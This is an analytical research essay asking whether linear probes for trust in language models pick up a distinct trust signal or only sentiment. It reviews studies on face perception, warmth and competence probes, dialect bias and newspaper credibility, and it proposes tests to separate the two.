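The main alternative to a distinct trust signal is valence, here meaning how positive or negative a text is. Suppose that 65% of trusted texts are positive and 65% of distrusted texts are negative. For 1,000 texts, half of them trusted, the numbers would be:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 325 | 175 |
| Distrusted | 175 | 325 |

A probe that detects only valence would label every positive text trusted and every negative text distrusted. It would classify trust correctly in 650 of the 1,000 texts, or 65%.

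A second probe that ignores valence and detects signs of sincerity would also score 65% if it classified 65% of the texts in each cell correctly. We could tell the two probes apart by testing them on equal numbers of texts from the four cells. The valence probe would fall to 50%, while the sincerity probe would stay at 65%.

The best trust probes of Yeo and colleagues scored between 62% and 67%, which is low enough that valence alone could explain the result. Their reviews also fit this explanation, because each writer described one good and one bad experience, so valence varies widely. Yeo and colleagues don't report how closely the trust labels correlate with valence. The correlation could even be negative, if readers suspect that glowing reviews are advertisements, and a probe could use it just as well by giving valence a negative weight.

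In the GPT-J study, valence could account for much of the similarity between the vectors. Debnath and colleagues built each vector from two contrasting sets of stories, and in most cases one set is pleasant and the other is not. Subtracting one from the other therefore puts valence into nearly every vector.

Some of the cosines fit this explanation. Confidence and cooperation, which are clearly favourable, have cosines of about 0.9 with trust, while expectation and dependency, which are neither good nor bad in themselves, have cosines of 0.22 and 0.18. Honesty (0.74) and integrity (0.56) have lower cosines than experience (0.90), even though they are closer in meaning to trust. The negative cosine for benevolence doesn't fit, and if that figure is correct, valence can't be the whole explanation.

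Comparing trust with happiness would be more informative. Both are among the 30 general concepts that Debnath and colleagues used to set their threshold. If trust were as close to happiness as it is to competence, we could learn little about trust from its similarity to competence.

### How closely human judgements follow valence

The rival explanation is plausible only if people's own trust judgements follow valence, and their judgements of faces do so closely. Oosterhof and Todorov asked 55 people to describe emotionally neutral faces in their own words, and grouped most of the descriptions into 14 traits. Another 327 people rated the faces on these traits and on dominance. The researchers dropped two traits on which people disagreed and applied PCA to the rest.

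The first component explained 63.3% of the variance, with all the favourable traits at one end and all the unfavourable ones at the other. The researchers interpreted this component as valence. When they repeated the analysis without the trustworthiness and dominance ratings, trustworthiness still correlated at 0.92 with the first component, so the two share about 85% of their variance. *Face evaluation*, a retrospective on this research, describes trustworthiness judgements as a proxy for whether a face seems good or bad.

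The result depends partly on the method, because PCA requires its components to be uncorrelated. *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (2021) found that the two-dimensional model held across regions with the original PCA, but much less well with a method that allows correlated dimensions. *The valence-dominance model applies to body perception* used such a method on judgements of people's bodies. One factor included "trustworthy", "responsible", "caring" and "intelligent", while the other included "happy" and "sociable".

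A stranger's neutral face also gives people little more than a general impression, whereas a text can give reasons to trust or distrust someone. Social psychologists often describe impressions of people in terms of warmth and competence, and some divide warmth into trust and sociability. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) reports ratings of trust, sociability and competence for 1,633 pairs, each consisting of a text, usually a tweet, and a person or group it mentions. Four to seven people rated each pair on each dimension, from −3 to 3.

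| Pair of ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Trust and sociability | 0.79 |
| Trust and sentiment | 0.72 |
| Trust and competence | 0.67 |
| Competence and sentiment | 0.61 |

The correlation of 0.72 is more than enough for the rival explanation. If both ratings follow a bell curve and a researcher splits each at its midpoint into "high" and "low", the two labels would agree for about 76% of texts. A correlation of only about 0.45 would produce 65% agreement.

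Two features of this collection limit the comparison with the PEACE reviews. The raters judged trust in the person the tweet was about, not in its writer. Most of the tweets also come from arguments about politicians and divisive issues, where people tend to deny that someone they oppose has any good qualities. This probably makes the correlations higher than they would be in ordinary writing.

Even so, 159 of the pairs, about a tenth, had a positive score on at least one dimension and a negative score on another. One tweet compares a politician to Hitler, and its average ratings were −3 for trust and 2 for competence. A researcher would need texts like this to separate a trust probe from a sentiment probe, although in this example trust follows sentiment and competence differs from it.

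Trust and valence are less closely linked in ratings of single words. For *Words of Warmth*, Mohammad (2025) collected ratings of how strongly about 26,000 English words suggest trustworthiness and sociability. Although the list excluded words with near-neutral valence, 38.6% of the words in it were associated with neither trustworthiness nor untrustworthiness. "Uplifting" scored 3 for sociability, the maximum, but only 0.67 for trust. Using a valence probe to measure trust would give this word a high score.

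People can also give the same overall rating for different reasons. *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and competent, but describe nurses mostly in terms of warmth and doctors mostly in terms of competence. A valence score would not capture this difference.

### Warmth and competence in models

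Like Yeo and colleagues, Deas and McKeown (2025) studied how the writer of a text comes across. In *Artificial Impressions*, they looked for impressions of the writer's warmth and competence in the activations of three instruction-tuned models. They had each model write roughly 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous" or "caring and unintelligent". They then trained separate linear probes for warmth and competence on each layer's MLP activations.

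At the best layers, the probes had F1 scores between 75% and 90% for warmth and between 75% and 85% for competence. They did better than bag-of-words classifiers at most layers. Those classifiers scored nearly 20 points higher on warmth than on competence, so vocabulary explains more of the result for warmth. The warm messages also contained more words for positive emotions, and Deas and McKeown did not control for sentiment, so a warmth probe could be largely a sentiment probe.

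The evidence that competence differs from sentiment is better. When Deas and McKeown applied the warmth and competence probes to 2,000 real messages, a lower competence score predicted more hedging in the replies of all three models. A lower warmth score predicted more hedging in one model and less in another, and had no significant effect in the third. If both probes had measured only sentiment, they should have predicted hedging in much the same way.

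The probes also gave texts in African American Language lower scores than matched texts in White Mainstream English for both warmth and competence. The difference was much clearer for competence, with a t-statistic (the average difference divided by its standard error) of −24.8, compared with −3.9 for warmth. The matched texts had the same content, so differences in what they praise or criticise can't explain the result. The competence probe seems to measure something other than sentiment, but part of what it measures is a stereotype about dialect.

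None of this establishes a separate signal for trust. Deas and McKeown used a model of impressions in which trust is part of warmth, the dimension that is harder to distinguish from sentiment. They did not divide warmth into trust and sociability.

### Credibility and validity in models

Source credibility is easier to separate from the sentiment of a text, because a researcher can change the source without changing the text. Liao and Cao did this with newspaper names, so the large differences in their model's credibility scores can't come from the wording of the articles.

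The experiment also used two versions of each article with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational phrasing. The newspaper influenced the credibility score about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence did. A poorly sourced article still counted as credible under a respected newspaper's name, while a well-sourced article under a disreputable name did not.

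The model could still have been responding to a general good or bad impression of each newspaper. Evidence against this is that when Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, the answer depended strongly on the article and hardly at all on the newspaper. A favourable impression of the *New York Times* that affected every judgement should have raised this score too. But the question is factual, so a general impression might affect judgements of credibility but not this answer. A firmer test would include newspapers that people dislike but consider accurate, and others that they like but consider unreliable.

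The reports in *Trust, but Don't Verify* were estimates about customers, advertising and disease, written in a neutral business style, so sentiment is unlikely to explain how the probe separated sound research methods from specious ones. The probe may instead have detected whether the technical language suited the subject, which is a cue to credibility but not necessarily to the writer's sincerity.

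The same study shows that a signal related to truth need not have a single direction. When each report appeared alone, probes could separate possible statistics from impossible ones. But a probe fitted to the public-health reports ranked every report on the other two subjects the wrong way round. The impossible statistics in public health were correlations that were too high, while those in the other subjects were figures that were too precise. The probes had evidently learned to detect particular kinds of error rather than whether a statistic was valid. When several sources appeared together, the probes performed at about chance.

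### The case for a distinct trust signal

The best argument against reducing the model's trust signal to sentiment starts from the appraisals that Yeo and colleagues could decode well, including fairness and certainty. Certainty differs from sentiment, since a customer can be certain that a product is terrible. If the trust signal depended on certainty, it would have to contain more than valence.

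The study doesn't establish that dependence, because it didn't compare the probes' directions. Joy was also among the best-decoded variables, as the valence explanation would predict. The fairness result is weaker evidence than the certainty result, because people usually describe fair treatment favourably.

The GPT-J study offers a second argument. Its trust vector is meant to represent Katherine's trust in Alice and not the reverse. A vector that captured who trusts whom would have to represent more than valence, because general pleasantness doesn't distinguish the person who trusts from the person who is trusted. The study doesn't show that its vector makes this distinction, however. Both women appear in the positive and negative stories, so subtracting the averages largely cancels out their names. The vector would then contain information about their roles only if GPT-J represents Katherine's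 trust in Alice differently from Alice's trust in Katherine.

The experiments on warmth, competence and credibility give better reason to expect that models represent more than sentiment about a writer or source. They make a trust signal distinct from sentiment plausible, but they don't show that either trust study found one.

The PEACE reviews already have pleasantness ratings, so they could provide a direct test without new data. A researcher could fit the trust probe to pleasant reviews, where valence varies less, and test it on unpleasant ones, then do the reverse. They could also remove the valence axis that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the three models in the trust study. Before fitting a trust probe, they would have to check that a new probe could no longer recover sentiment.

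A trust probe that failed these tests might still be measuring what the labels measure. If readers rely on valence when they decide whom to believe, then valence is part of perceived trustworthiness, and removing it removes part of what the probe is supposed to detect. If readers' ratings of pleasantness predict the trust labels as well as the probe does, there is no need to assume the probe has found anything else. If the probe predicts the labels of new reviews better than those ratings do, it must be using other information, which could then be compared with certainty, writing style and review length.
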